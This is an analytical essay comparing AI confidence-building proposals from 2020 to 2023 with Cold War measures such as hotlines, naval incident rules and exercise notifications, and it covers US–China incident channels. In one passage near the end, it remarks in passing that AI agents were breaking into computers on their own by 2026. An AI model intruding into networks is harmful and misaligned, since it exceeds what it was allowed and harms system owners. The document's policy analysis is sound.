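# Recurring and Missing Measures in Proposed Confidence-Building Lists for AI

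## What a confidence-building measure is

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step that states take, usually voluntarily, to reduce misperception and the risk of a conflict that neither side wants. Examples include a direct line between two capitals and a letter warning a neighbor of an upcoming army exercise. The practice developed during the Cold War, and states later extended it to outer space, computer networks and biological research. Since about 2020, researchers, AI companies and UN bodies have proposed CBMs for artificial intelligence, often in catalogs, which are published lists of named measures that states could adopt. Some catalogs cover only communication and openness, while others also include limits and inspections. The history of the term affects how to interpret this difference.

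Diplomats never settled on one definition. *Confidence- and Security-Building Measures in the New Europe* (Lachowski, 2004), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, quotes a much-cited one, that confidence building involves "the communication of credible evidence of the absence of feared threats". Because the evidence must be credible, a government that announces peaceful intentions must also give its rival some reason to believe the announcement. The UN's standard definition is broader. According to Puscas's *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, it defines CBMs as planned procedures that prevent hostilities, avert escalation, lower military tension and build trust between countries.

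A classic arms-control treaty limits the number of missiles, tanks or soldiers. Lachowski calls this structural or "hard" arms control, and describes CBMs as operational or "soft" arms control, which deals with what armed forces do and what other states believe about their purpose. Two armies that agree to set up a hotline and give advance notice of exercises keep all their tanks but give up some of their ability to surprise each other.

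CBMs also usually differ from treaties in legal form. A treaty is legally binding, whereas many CBMs are political promises and some are only understandings. *A Handbook of Confidence-Building Measures for Regional Security* (Krepon, McCoy and Rudolph, 1993) counts unilateral and tacit steps as CBMs, including the unpublished ground rules that India and Pakistan followed for exercises and flights along their border. Krepon thinks CBMs are easier to negotiate than formal arms-control agreements partly because of this difference in legal form.

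The boundary between confidence-building measures (CBMs) and arms control is not sharp. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline, Kennedy (1963) called it a "limited but practical step forward in arms control and disarmament". *Accord at Stockholm*, a 1986 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described a package of CBMs as the first arms-control agreement since SALT II, the 1979 US–Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons.

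### The Cold War precedents

In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed an early confidence-building measure called "open skies", under which the superpowers would allow reconnaissance flights over each other's territory and post ground observers at key sites. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to legalize espionage, and states did not sign a treaty of this kind until 1992.

After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct communications link, or hotline, for use in emergencies. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), signed at Geneva on June 20, provided for a telegraph cable and a radiotelegraph circuit. According to Puscas, the two sides used the link during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* (2020) describes the purpose of a hotline as reducing the danger of accident,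 miscalculation or surprise attack. According to *Hotline*, a page of the Federation of American Scientists, American negotiators wanted to reserve it for military crises that moved too fast for ordinary diplomacy. A hotline helps when a leader has to decide whether an ambiguous event is an attack, but it doesn't reveal anything in advance or forbid either side from doing anything.

The next agreement did prohibit specific actions. In the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships had bumped into each other, and aircraft of both sides had made threatening passes. The United States proposed talks in 1968, the Soviet Union accepted in 1970, and the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea agreement at the Moscow summit in May 1972. According to the FAS summary, commanders may not simulate attacks on the other side's ships, launch objects toward them or shine lights on their bridges, and surveillance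 ships must keep a safe distance. Each side generally gives three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft. The two sides report incidents through naval attachés, and their delegations meet every year to review the record.

FAS stresses that the agreement does not directly affect the size or weaponry of either navy. It does restrict what captains and pilots may do, so Raynova (2016), in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, classifies it as "restraint". John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1985 that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s. He represented one of the parties, and nobody can say how many collisions there would have been without the rules, but US–Soviet relations were bad at the time and an American official had little reason to flatter Moscow. The agreement also outlived the Soviet Union. The U.S.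 Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018) reports that American and Russian delegations held their annual review in Moscow that July.

The term "confidence-building measure" entered everyday diplomacy with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which thirty-five states, including the two superpowers, promised to announce large military maneuvers in Europe ahead of time. Troops massing for an exercise look much like troops massing for an invasion. If neighbors know the place, dates and numbers, they can compare what they see with what they were told, and treat a large unannounced gathering as a warning sign.

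The terms were modest. They called for 21 days' notice of maneuvers involving more than 25,000 troops, according to the short history that prefaces the later Stockholm text in the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference* (1986). Notice of smaller maneuvers and invitations to foreign observers were voluntary. On Soviet soil, the measures covered only a strip 250 kilometers deep along the European border. The act was politically but not legally binding.

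The 1981 political crisis in Poland showed the limits of these procedures. That spring, four Warsaw Pact armies exercised on Polish territory without notice, on the ground that they involved fewer than 25,000 troops in total. Other states had no right to send inspectors to check. In the autumn, Lachowski reports, Moscow left out the size of another maneuver, apparently about 100,000 troops, and described its location so loosely that the area was roughly as large as Poland. He concludes that a state could use the procedures to put pressure on a neighbor, which was the opposite of their purpose.

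The Stockholm Document of 1986 addressed these failures fairly directly. It lowered the threshold for notice to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, lengthened the notice period to 42 days, and extended the zone to the Ural Mountains. It also required states to invite observers to exercises of 17,000 troops or more. (The copy of the OSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986) in circulation gives 7,000, surely a misprint, since land exercises of that size did not require notice.) Each state could send two observers to confirm that the exercise was not threatening, though the host could keep them out of restricted sites.

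Two further provisions matter most for the comparison with AI. The first let a state that suspected a breach demand an inspection, from the ground or the air, which the other side could not refuse. The Soviet Union had resisted such inspections until the late summer of 1986. The second prohibited exercises of more than 40,000 troops unless the host had announced them a year ahead, and exercises of more than 75,000 unless it had forecast them two years ahead. To mark the change, the participants called the new measures confidence- and *security*-building measures, or CSBMs.

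The Vienna Document of 1990 went further on information and inspection. States exchanged data every year on their forces and military budgets, could question each other about unusual military activity, and met annually to assess compliance. Despite high expectations, the negotiators could not agree in 1990 to restrict exercises more tightly than Stockholm had, although a 1992 revision added some restrictions. NATO also blocked a Soviet proposal to cover naval forces.

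Analysts disagree about how much CBMs achieved. Krepon credits them with making formal arms-control agreements easier to reach. Lachowski is more doubtful about Europe. He attributes the 1990 treaty that cut conventional forces there to the peaceful revolutions in the East, and considers CBMs a catalyst at most. He also finds that the measures were poorly suited to the 1990s wars in the Balkans and the Caucasus, because negotiators had designed them for a standoff between two stable blocs.

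### What the term covers

The UN keeps a running collection of military CBMs from all regions, published in *Military confidence building measures* by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). The collection sorts them into five types.

| UN type | Examples from the repository |
|---|---|
| Communication and coordination | Hotline between heads of state; advance notice of missile tests |
| Observation and verification | Missions that check declared forces and equipment; surveillance flights over each other's territory |
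| Military constraint | Restrictions on the type or number of weapons in use; demilitarized zones |
| Training and education | Teaching CBMs in military academies; exchanging instructors |
| Cooperation and integration | Joint crisis-management centers; joint research centers |

The Canadian scholar James Macintosh sorted confidence-building measures into three classes in a 1996 monograph for his country's foreign ministry. Information measures include hotlines, data exchanges, advance notice and contacts between officers, so this class would cover most of the UN's training and cooperation entries. Verification measures, such as inspections, overflights and sensors, let one party check another's statements or conduct. Constraint measures limit what a party may do or build, and Macintosh divided them by whether they restrict activities, the deployment of forces, or technology. His technology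 constraints include bans on field-testing new designs and on producing specified new systems.

Limits and inspections are therefore ordinary confidence-building measures. Of the 95 entries in the UN repository, 27 are listed under constraint and nine under observation and verification, together more than a third. A few of the 27, such as joint mapping of a demilitarized zone, hardly restrain anyone, but most do. When a list for AI contains no limits or inspections, as with the one from a 2023 workshop held by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, the definition did not require leaving them out, so the omission was a choice, whether for good reasons or bad.

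Cold War CBMs offer ample precedent for limits on the use of AI, but little for limits on its development. A limit on use restricts how or where a system operates (keeping humans in control of nuclear launch, for instance), while a limit on development restricts building systems in the first place. The naval agreement restricted conduct at sea, Stockholm restricted exercises, and the UN repository refers to weapons "in use" and to where troops and heavy weapons may be placed. Nothing in the repository restricts research or production. The technology class in Macintosh's respected definition of a CBM does cover such restrictions, but none of the agreements from 1963 to 1990 described above contains one. States that wanted to cap what the other side built generally turned to treaties.

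Puscas observes that, in multilateral forums, states have promoted constraint measures less often than transparency and cooperation measures. They have promoted constraints more often between two rivals or within a region. Her typology still includes constraints, as "measures to avoid" beside "measures to take". She counts a measure as a constraint only if it is worded as a call for restraint. Otherwise nearly every measure would qualify, since a rule about announcing troop movements also discourages unannounced ones.

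### Applying the idea to AI

The newer proposals mostly concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. They can write text and software, answer scientific questions and carry out tasks on a computer. A developer trains a model by using a vast body of data to adjust its internal numbers until its outputs improve. Training requires compute, the computing power of thousands of specialized chips, which engineers count in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Afterwards the developer runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do and how safely it behaves.

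Most of these developers are private companies, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the United States and DeepSeek in China. Cold War measures could assume that a government knew what its own military was doing, such as how many divisions would take part in an exercise. But a government may know rather little about a training run inside a company's data center, and it cannot notify a rival of a run that nobody has reported to it. Software is also harder to monitor from aircraft than tanks are.

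Other fields have had a similar problem. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, states file yearly declarations about laboratories, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants. Puscas describes the filing as sparse and inconsistent, partly because states lack trained staff but more persistently because they lack the will. Some governments may declare no major change while their biotechnology industry advances a great deal, and a declaration that contradicts public information can lower trust. In outer space, talks among states on putting CBMs into practice stalled, and commercial operators began to define good practice among themselves to protect their investments. Puscas calls the result "unofficial CBMs".

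The lack of an agreed definition of AI is another obstacle to confidence-building measures (CBMs), and delegates reportedly raised it at a May 2024 workshop. Other participants pointed out that states developed CBMs for space without ever agreeing on what a space weapon is.

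## Which measures the lists of 2020 to 2023 contain

Between 2020 and 2023, five publications proposed confidence-building measures for AI. Four cover military use of AI in weapons, warning systems or command posts. The fifth, which came out of the 2023 workshop held by OpenAI and Berkeley, covers foundation models, the broad class of adaptable models that includes frontier models. The military and foundation-model proposals overlap less than one might expect.

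### Four publications on military AI

The earliest source is *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, an article in *Orbis* by Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020). They argue that states cannot be certain how a new technology changes the unwritten rules of warfare until armies have fought with it. They also argue that talks modelled on those of the Cold War could speed up this learning, provided that states adapt the old measures to present conditions. In the abstract, they argue for CBMs in general without naming a particular measure, so the table below omits the article, though later authors draw on it.

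The first catalog, *AI and International Stability*, followed in January 2021. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon working group on autonomous-weapons policy, wrote it for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. They present their measures to scholars and policymakers as ideas for further study, without advocating any of them.

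Horowitz and Scharre fear an unintended war. A soldier at a contested border can understand an order to defend a territorial claim without starting a war, but an autonomous drone follows its programming even when that programming no longer fits the situation. If the drone fires, the other side may not know whether anyone intended it to. Horowitz and Scharre also fear that competition will push militaries to test their systems less thoroughly.

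Their list contains thirteen measures. Four are broad. States could promote principles for military AI, encourage unofficial talks among academics, open direct talks between armed forces, and agree on a code of conduct. Seven more respond to the technical limits of AI. Governments could publicly stress the importance of testing, publish how they test military systems, agree on common testing standards, and share civilian research on safety. They could also sign an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, mark such systems so that others can recognize them, and keep them out of certain areas. The remaining two concern nuclear weapons.

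The measures on testing have a drawback, because a country that learns to test better will field more reliable weapons. Its rivals have to decide whether they would rather face reliable systems or accident-prone ones. Horowitz and Scharre think governments can reduce this problem by publishing their bureaucratic procedures for testing and keeping the technical details secret. The US military already does something similar with legal reviews of new weapons, promoting strict reviews abroad without sharing its own.

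The incidents agreement is modeled on the 1972 US–Soviet naval agreement. States would agree on how unmanned ships and aircraft behave near one another, share information about deployments in disputed areas, and consult when questions arise. Horowitz and Scharre mention a hotline only in parentheses, as a possible part of this agreement. A rule about a drone's behavior is easier to check than a rule about its software, because outsiders can watch what the drone does but cannot inspect its code. If no agreement is possible, a country could announce on its own that its autonomous ships will fire back when attacked. Horowitz and Scharre think the result could be stable if every country adopted that rule and none fired first.

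Three of the thirteen measures simply limit how AI is used. Under the first, nuclear powers would keep humans in control of every launch decision, which would rule out a "dead hand" system that retaliates automatically after an attack has killed the country's leaders. The Soviet Union reportedly built a semi-automatic one, called Perimeter. A state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike might feel safer with such a system, and without one it might be quicker to strike first in a crisis or to launch on a false alarm. Horowitz and Scharre think cheating would do little harm here, since most states would sign only if they already followed the rule.

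The second limit would ban uncrewed submarines and aircraft that carry nuclear weapons. It would not affect missiles, which fly one way. To the authors' knowledge, no nuclear state deployed such a craft in 2021, although Russian officers had raised the idea of an uncrewed nuclear bomber, and Russia was reportedly developing a nuclear-armed underwater vehicle. The third limit would keep autonomous systems out of agreed places, such as a demilitarized zone or the flight path of airliners. Governments may resist this limit in disputed areas, where it would help most, because staying out can look like giving up a claim.

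Horowitz and Scharre call arms control a valuable topic but leave it out of scope. They define it broadly enough to include agreements not to research, develop or produce a weapon. They also borrow Marie-France Desjardins's four categories of CBMs (communication, inspections and observers, rules of the road, and limits on military operations), but none of their thirteen measures is an inspection.

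The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created and former Google chief Eric Schmidt chaired, published its final report for the US government and Congress in March 2021. Chapter 4, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, groups its advice on strategic risk under four headings: continue rigorous testing, discuss risks with competitors, develop international standards, and limit specific applications.

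According to the main recommendations quoted by HSToday, a homeland-security news site, the United States should affirm publicly that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and seek the same commitment from Russia and China. It should also establish venues for discussing AI's effect on crisis stability with competitors, and develop international standards for building, testing and using autonomous weapons. According to Marine Corps Times' *Wakeup call report calls for massive AI investments to counter China* (2021), the commission wanted American officials to use the channel to warn that unsafe systems could cause escalation, and to compare views on how a conventional conflict might escalate.

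The commission rejected a global ban on autonomous weapons. According to Defense One's (2021) summary of the chapter, it judged that militaries can use them lawfully and that the Pentagon has procedures to ensure this. It also argued that a treaty would bind only the United States and its allies, because Russian or Chinese commitments "likely would be empty ones" (quoted in the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*). Yet it asked the same two governments for a commitment on nuclear launch. The two positions can be reconciled because the nuclear commitment would change little for the United States, whose policy already requires human authorization, while a ban on autonomous weapons would deny it a capability it wanted.

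CNAS's *Transcript from Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021) records a panel of specialists discussing the chapter in the week it came out. Scharre called the nuclear pledge a bare minimum and did not see how rivals who could not agree even on that would agree on anything harder. Helen Toner, of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, pointed out that the commission also wanted the United States to pursue technical means of verifying compliance with future arms-control agreements on AI-enabled weapons.

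The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) began its work on confidence-building measures for AI in 2022 with a framing paper by Puscas, two years before her longer study. The paper is mostly a plan for a project in which UNIDIR would first map the technical and military risks of AI, then bring together governments, companies and academics to work out suitable measures. Puscas addresses states and covers military uses in general, from logistics to targeting. She wants to prevent accidents from escalating, such as a drone straying into a neighbor's airspace at a tense moment.

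Puscas writes that states could, for example, restrict the use of AI in areas of exceptionally high risk, such as nuclear operations, or write guidelines for the cybersecurity of AI systems. She presents the autonomous incidents agreement in a text box and credits it to Horowitz and Scharre. She treats national AI strategies as an early form of CBM because they show other states that a government intends to build safe systems. She also writes that CBMs generally need not limit a country's development or adoption of AI.

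### The 2023 workshop as a worked example

Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) wrote up the OpenAI–Berkeley workshop in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: Workshop Proceedings*. Participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society designed measures in small groups. The proceedings address laboratories as well as states, because private companies build most foundation models and could adopt many of the measures themselves.

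Shoker and colleagues worry about accidents, escalation, the spread of weapons and interference with diplomacy. One of their examples is a fake video from March 2022 in which the Ukrainian president appeared to tell his soldiers to surrender. They left out cyber risks, reasoning that other forums already deal with them.

Even a short document like this one is hard to count, because its summary, introduction and body do not match. The abstract contains six measures:

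- crisis hotlines;
- incident sharing, meaning reports of AI accidents, near misses or misuse;
- model, transparency and system cards, documents in which a developer describes a model's intended uses, limits and test results;
- content provenance and watermarks, which show where a piece of media came from and whether AI made it;
- collaborative red-teaming, in which people deliberately probe a model for dangerous abilities, together with table-top exercises, in which they talk through a simulated crisis;
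- dataset and evaluation sharing, chiefly of material for testing whether a model refuses dangerous requests.

The introduction lists seven measures because it separates red-teaming from table-top exercises. The body contains an eighth, under the heading "Policies and Procedures", which appears in neither list. This section proposes that states share their methods for testing AI-enabled systems and publish their rules for buying and approving them. A government that wanted to reveal less could name the officials who approve worrying capabilities, or say which capabilities require their approval. This measure most resembles the Pentagon-style transparency about testing in the CNAS report.

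Shoker and colleagues state that their categories draw on the UN's list, which has five types, but they use four. They keep communication and coordination, observation and verification, and cooperation and integration, and they add transparency. They mention training only in a remark that table-top exercises could also count as education, and they drop military constraint without comment.

Observation and verification remains a category but contains no measure for AI. The passage cites inspections under older treaties and then turns to American export controls on advanced chips. The authors concede that export controls are not necessarily CBMs, and they doubt that controls on hardware will be enough to prevent misuse. They propose nothing that states could declare or inspect. The passage also wrongly lists the Biological Weapons Convention among treaties with third-party verification. That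 convention has no verification regime, as Horowitz had remarked on the CNAS panel two years earlier.

Verification comes up elsewhere in the proceedings. Shoker and colleagues suggest that tracing AI output to its source could help states check whether others keep to agreed restrictions. Some participants proposed access to shared testing facilities and data as a reward for states that accept monitoring. Two of the small groups separately raised the idea of an "IAEA for AI", after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, though the proceedings call the analogy potentially problematic. These ideas depend on someone finding a way to check compliance, and none of them includes one.

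### Counting the measures

A measure counts as named (N) if the catalog proposes it as a step that states or laboratories could take, whether in a list, under its own heading or as an explicit example. It counts as discussed (D) if the text mentions it only as history, as a difficulty, as an optional part of another measure or as a subject for research. A dash means it is absent. For the NSCAI, only the recommendations count.

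"Verification" here has its diplomatic meaning of one party checking on another. Engineers use the word for checking that a system meets its specification, which is also how the word is used in the NSCAI's testing procedures. A compute declaration is a report of a country's or company's AI chips, or of training runs above a certain size.

| Catalog | Hotline | Incident sharing | System cards or testing procedures | Evaluation sharing | Red-teaming or exercises | Content provenance | Compute declaration | Verification | Limit on use | Limit on development |
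|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Scharre, 2021 | D | D | N | – | – | – | – | D | N | D |
| NSCAI, 2021 | – | – | N | – | – | – | – | D | N | – |
| Puscas, 2022 | – | D | D | – | – | – | – | D | N | D |
| Shoker and colleagues, 2023 | N | N | N | N | N | N | – | D | D | D |
| Catalogs naming it | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Not counting looser mentions, such as the hotline in the CNAS parenthesis, only two measures appear in more than one of the four catalogs. Three catalogs name system cards or testing procedures, and three name a limit on use. By the same count, hotlines, incident sharing, evaluation sharing, red-teaming and content provenance appear only in the 2023 proceedings.

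The claim that constraints were missing before 2024 is wrong about limits on use, which the military catalogs contain from the start. It is more accurate about limits on development, which three catalogs mention but none proposes. All four mention verification, but none proposes it as a step between states or mentions compute declarations.

Several of these marks are debatable. For example, the NSCAI's advice on verification is an actual recommendation, so a more generous rule would mark it N.

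Following the commission's advice would produce tools for treaties that did not yet exist, but it would not oblige any state to submit to a check. Despite its title, the autonomous incidents agreement consists mainly of rules of conduct and information about deployments. It contains no duty to report accidents, so it gets only a D under incident sharing. Shoker and colleagues nevertheless cite it as a forerunner of their own incident-sharing proposal. The weakest D is the one for verification in Puscas's paper, which rests on a remark that CBMs have been hard to verify because they are voluntary.

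The ten columns also fit some catalogs better than others. Six of the thirteen measures from Horowitz and Scharre have no column: principles, academic talks, military talks, a code of conduct, shared safety research and the marking of autonomous systems. The marking proposal slightly resembles content provenance, since both let an observer know whether a machine is at work, but it concerns paint, lights or radio signals on vehicles. The most important omission is talks between governments. Both American lists of 2021 recommend or suggest them, so a column for dialogue would have shown another recurring measure.

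### Military lists and the frontier list

Only military catalogs name a limit on use, and their example is always nuclear. Such a limit is easy to state for nuclear weapons because a known set of governments controls them, the decision to launch is a single identifiable act, and several American generals had already spoken in favor of restraint. In 2019 Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who headed the Pentagon's AI center, rejected an American dead-hand system, and General Robin Rand, a former head of the Air Force's nuclear command, had said in 2016 that he wanted a crew aboard the new bomber. The NSCAI's first recommendation is that the government publicly declare its existing practice.

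The 2023 proceedings contain no comparable limits on the use of foundation models. Shoker and colleagues suggest that states could develop norms for using AI-generated content in a crisis and commit to labeling such content in their diplomacy, but a promise to label a video does not limit which videos a government makes. They also mention that hotlines can clarify red lines, but they propose no red lines for AI. The proceedings therefore get a D for limits on use, and a reader of this document alone would conclude that early catalogs contained no constraints.

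The military catalogs, in turn, lack most of the workshop's measures. Neither Horowitz and Scharre nor Puscas proposes sharing evaluations, red-teaming together or tracing synthetic media. The Pentagon's systems of 2021 did not write text for the public, and content provenance had little to do with a drone at a disputed border. Only testing appears in both groups. Horowitz and Scharre's CNAS proposal would have militaries publish how they test weapons but deliberately withhold the results, while Shoker and colleagues want developers to publish results for particular models in system cards.

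### How independent the lists are

The groups behind these lists did not work separately, so their agreement on a measure is weaker evidence that it is a good idea. Horowitz co-wrote both the *Orbis* article and the CNAS report. On the day CNAS published the report, Horowitz and Kahn (2021) made the case to the incoming administration in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *How Joe Biden can use confidence-building measures for military uses of AI*. Horowitz and Scharre had also both been consultants to the NSCAI, as Scharre disclosed at the CNAS panel. Horowitz admitted that neither of them was fully unbiased, said the commissioners "wrote whatever they wanted" after asking for advice, and was pleased that they had taken up some of his ideas.

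In the UN paper, Puscas also cites Horowitz and Scharre, both for the incidents agreement and for her example of restricting AI in nuclear operations. All three mentions of a limit on use therefore trace back to the same two people, as authors, advisers or cited sources. They didn't invent the idea, which was already American practice, but the 3 in that column of the table represents much less than three independent judgments.

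The workshop was less independent of the earlier work than its proceedings' author list suggests. The proceedings name 23 authors, and neither Horowitz nor Scharre is among them. Ten worked at AI companies: five at OpenAI, two each at Anthropic and Hugging Face, and one at Microsoft. But two worked at CNAS, and Lauren Kahn, co-author of the *Orbis* article, commented on a draft. Shoker and colleagues cite that article, the CNAS report, the NSCAI's chapter 4, Puscas's paper and a further article by Horowitz and Kahn. They draw on this work to argue that CBMs suit AI because states can easily modify or discard them, and can start small and build up to formal rules.

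The 2023 proceedings also cite a report on AI in nuclear command systems for the idea that rivals might develop tests together. Wehsener, Reddie and Walker, who co-wrote the proceedings, had helped to write that report. Content provenance came from an industry coalition that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, and system cards came from machine-learning research and laboratory practice. These five or so additions draw less on Horowitz and his co-authors than the rest of the 2023 list does. But most of them appear in no other catalog before 2024, so their independent origin gives no evidence about whether measures recur.

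The lists would show some agreement even without common authors, because anyone looking for a way to prevent accidental war will come across the same precedents, such as the 1963 hotline and the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement. Horowitz and Scharre point to a Chinese example. In February 2020, months before the *Orbis* article, Senior Colonel Zhou Bo of the People's Liberation Army called for CBMs between the United States and China, including on military AI, and used the Incidents at Sea agreement as his model. His article is better evidence of independent convergence than any pair of catalogs in the table, since no named author of those catalogs worked for a Chinese or Russian institution. However, it was one officer's opinion, and the Chinese government had not adopted it.

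## Hotlines and incident sharing

Of the four early catalogs, only the 2023 workshop proceedings list a crisis hotline and incident sharing as measures. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a "communication channel" for AI incidents, which journalists have called a hotline, an alert system and a notification system, though these are different things. Two governments could have a crisis hotline without incident sharing, or the reverse. A hotline carries urgent messages between governments and goes unused on most days, whereas incident sharing is routine and of little use unless people use it often.

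### How the two measures work

Computer security offers a good model for keeping them apart. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed on three separate connections for cyber incidents, which the White House's *FACT SHEET* on the agreement describes:

- The US Computer Emergency Readiness Team and its Russian counterpart would regularly send each other technical details of malicious software that seemed to come from the other's territory.
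- Either government could put a formal question about an incident through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, two offices in Washington and Moscow that have been in contact since 1987 and have staff on duty around the clock.
- The US cybersecurity coordinator and the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council would have a secure voice line for managing a crisis directly.

The exchange between the emergency teams is incident sharing, and the voice line is a hotline. Questions sent through the nuclear centers fall somewhere between the two, since they are formal and fairly urgent but don't need a senior official on the phone. According to Security Magazine, the two governments would also use the centers to warn each other of cyber exercises that might look like attacks.

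For AI, the steps would differ roughly as follows.

| Step | Crisis hotline | Incident sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An event that one side may mistake for an attack | An accident, near miss or misuse from which others could learn |
| Threshold | High: danger to life or to critical systems | Low: includes events that harmed nobody |
| Sender | An official with authority to speak for the government | Technical staff at a company or agency, usually through a national body |
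| Message | What happened, what the sender is doing about it, what it asks of the other side | Cause, affected systems, warning signs, remedy |
| Receiver | A duty officer who can reach national leaders quickly | Specialists who can act on the details |
| What follows | A reply, further calls, contact between technicians | Warnings to others and an entry in a shared record |

The threshold for using a hotline is hard to set. Officials may delay a warning while they argue over whether an event meets a high threshold, but a low one lets in so many minor reports that a duty officer may pass on a serious one no faster than the rest. The 2013 agreement eased this problem because an official who was unsure could send a question through the nuclear centers without declaring a crisis.

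AI also makes messages harder to trust. Shoker and colleagues expect deepfakes that can hold a live conversation and pause at the right moments. Seeing a familiar face on a video call would then be weak evidence of who was calling. A dedicated line between two known offices helps because the receiver can rely on the equipment instead of the caller's face.

It may also be unclear who, or what, made a decision. Shoker and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with the Aegis air-defense system, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. In their account, the system first identified the plane as military and later as civilian, but the crew stuck with the first identification. The commander of a nearby ship had correctly judged that the plane was civilian, but he trusted the Aegis over his own judgment and said nothing. A hotline can pass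 on only what the caller knows, which may be very little in the first hours after an accident. If an American official had called Tehran in the first hour, he would probably have repeated the crew's mistake in good faith.

Shoker and colleagues warn that, in a world with three major military powers, one could exploit crisis communication between the other two. They don't explain how, but a false message or a well-timed provocation would be obvious ways to do it.

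### What to report, and why anyone would

Incident sharing is common in aviation, health care and cybersecurity. Shoker and colleagues give an example from the US Navy, which had fitted the destroyer USS John S. McCain with touchscreen controls. In 2017 the crew became confused about the settings, and the ship collided with another vessel off Singapore, killing ten sailors. Any navy that uses touchscreens on the bridge could learn from the accident without finding out anything secret about the ship.

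Public databases of AI incidents exist, but in April 2023 they consisted mainly of journalists' investigations, so they missed incidents that companies kept private. Participants in the 2023 workshop suggested a similar database for incidents that affect international security, possibly focusing on unusual vulnerabilities and unexpected model behavior. They could not settle what would count as an incident, why anyone would report one, or how to get accurate reports without exposing trade secrets and users' private data.

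For the definition of an incident, Shoker and colleagues suggest separating dangerous new capabilities, such as a model's ability to design a toxic agent, from large-scale misuse, such as a disinformation campaign. The distinction matters in practice because outsiders can find traces of a campaign, but a capability that a laboratory discovers in its own tests may stay unknown to everyone else until the laboratory reports it. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, whom VOA interviewed about the 2026 channel, instead distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. That division suits a crisis better, because the government receiving the message will first want to know whether the incident was deliberate.

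The incentive problem is worse, because a company that reports an accident admits a fault that its customers, regulators and competitors may use against it. Governments have similar worries. On September 8, 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models. China called the accusation groundless. A Chinese official who reported an accident at one of those firms would give Washington something more to use against China. The main reason to report anyway is that the other side may find out on its own, and an early explanation looks better than a late one.

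Shoker and colleagues point to methods other industries use to protect secrets, such as anonymizing or encrypting reports, or sending them through a trusted third party under a non-disclosure agreement. These methods work less well between rivals. Removing a company's name hides little when only a handful of companies could have had the accident, and no court would enforce a non-disclosure agreement between Washington and Beijing. Laboratories that already know one another have the easier option of meeting informally.

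### The comparison with computer emergency teams

The workshop's participants thought an international body for AI incidents could resemble a Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT). A CERT is a standing group of specialists that collects reports of attacks and software flaws, works out what happened, warns others who may be exposed and helps victims recover. Many countries have a national CERT, and EU institutions share one.

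These teams show how to share a useful warning without revealing much. A company that finds a malicious program on its network can send the team the program's digital fingerprint, a short code that identifies the file. Other networks can then block the same file without learning whose computers it reached or what was on them.

AI incidents differ from those usually reported to CERTs in two ways. A company that goes to a CERT is usually the victim of an attack, while a laboratory that reports an AI accident will often have caused it, and so has more to lose by reporting it. A fix is also less likely to work elsewhere. A software patch protects everyone who runs the same program, but a dangerous behavior may be specific to one company's model. Details that would help other laboratories check their own models for the behavior, such as the prompts that triggered it, could also help someone exploit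 it.

The comparison fits much better for AI agents that break into computers. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. When it enters a network, it leaves the same kinds of traces as a human hacker, so the CERTs' methods could be used almost unchanged. The 2023 workshop didn't pursue this because it had left cyber risks to other forums. That was reasonable when chatbots mostly produced text, but three years later AI agents were breaking into computers on their own.

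### The call that China did not take

In February 2023, the US military shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, believing it was a spy balloon. US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin then tried to reach the People's Liberation Army (PLA) by hotline, but the PLA refused the call.

Shoker and colleagues cite two explanations that researchers gave to the *Christian Science Monitor* shortly afterwards. One is that the PLA sees CBMs and openness as a disadvantage because they make "increasingly brazen behavior" seem normal. On this view, a reliable line makes American surveillance near China less dangerous, so the Americans will do more of it. The other, from one researcher, is that American military culture rewards people for avoiding escalation, whereas Chinese officers mainly want to escape blame for a mistake and would rather let somebody else bring bad news to the leadership.

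Better procedures would help only if the second explanation is right. An officer who fears blame is safer if a written rule requires him to pass on certain kinds of messages within the hour. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University recommends similar procedures for AI, with designated contact points, agreed classes of incident and emergency procedures. But if the PLA refuses calls as a matter of policy, because it thinks a safer rivalry favors the United States, its officers still won't answer, however good their instructions are.

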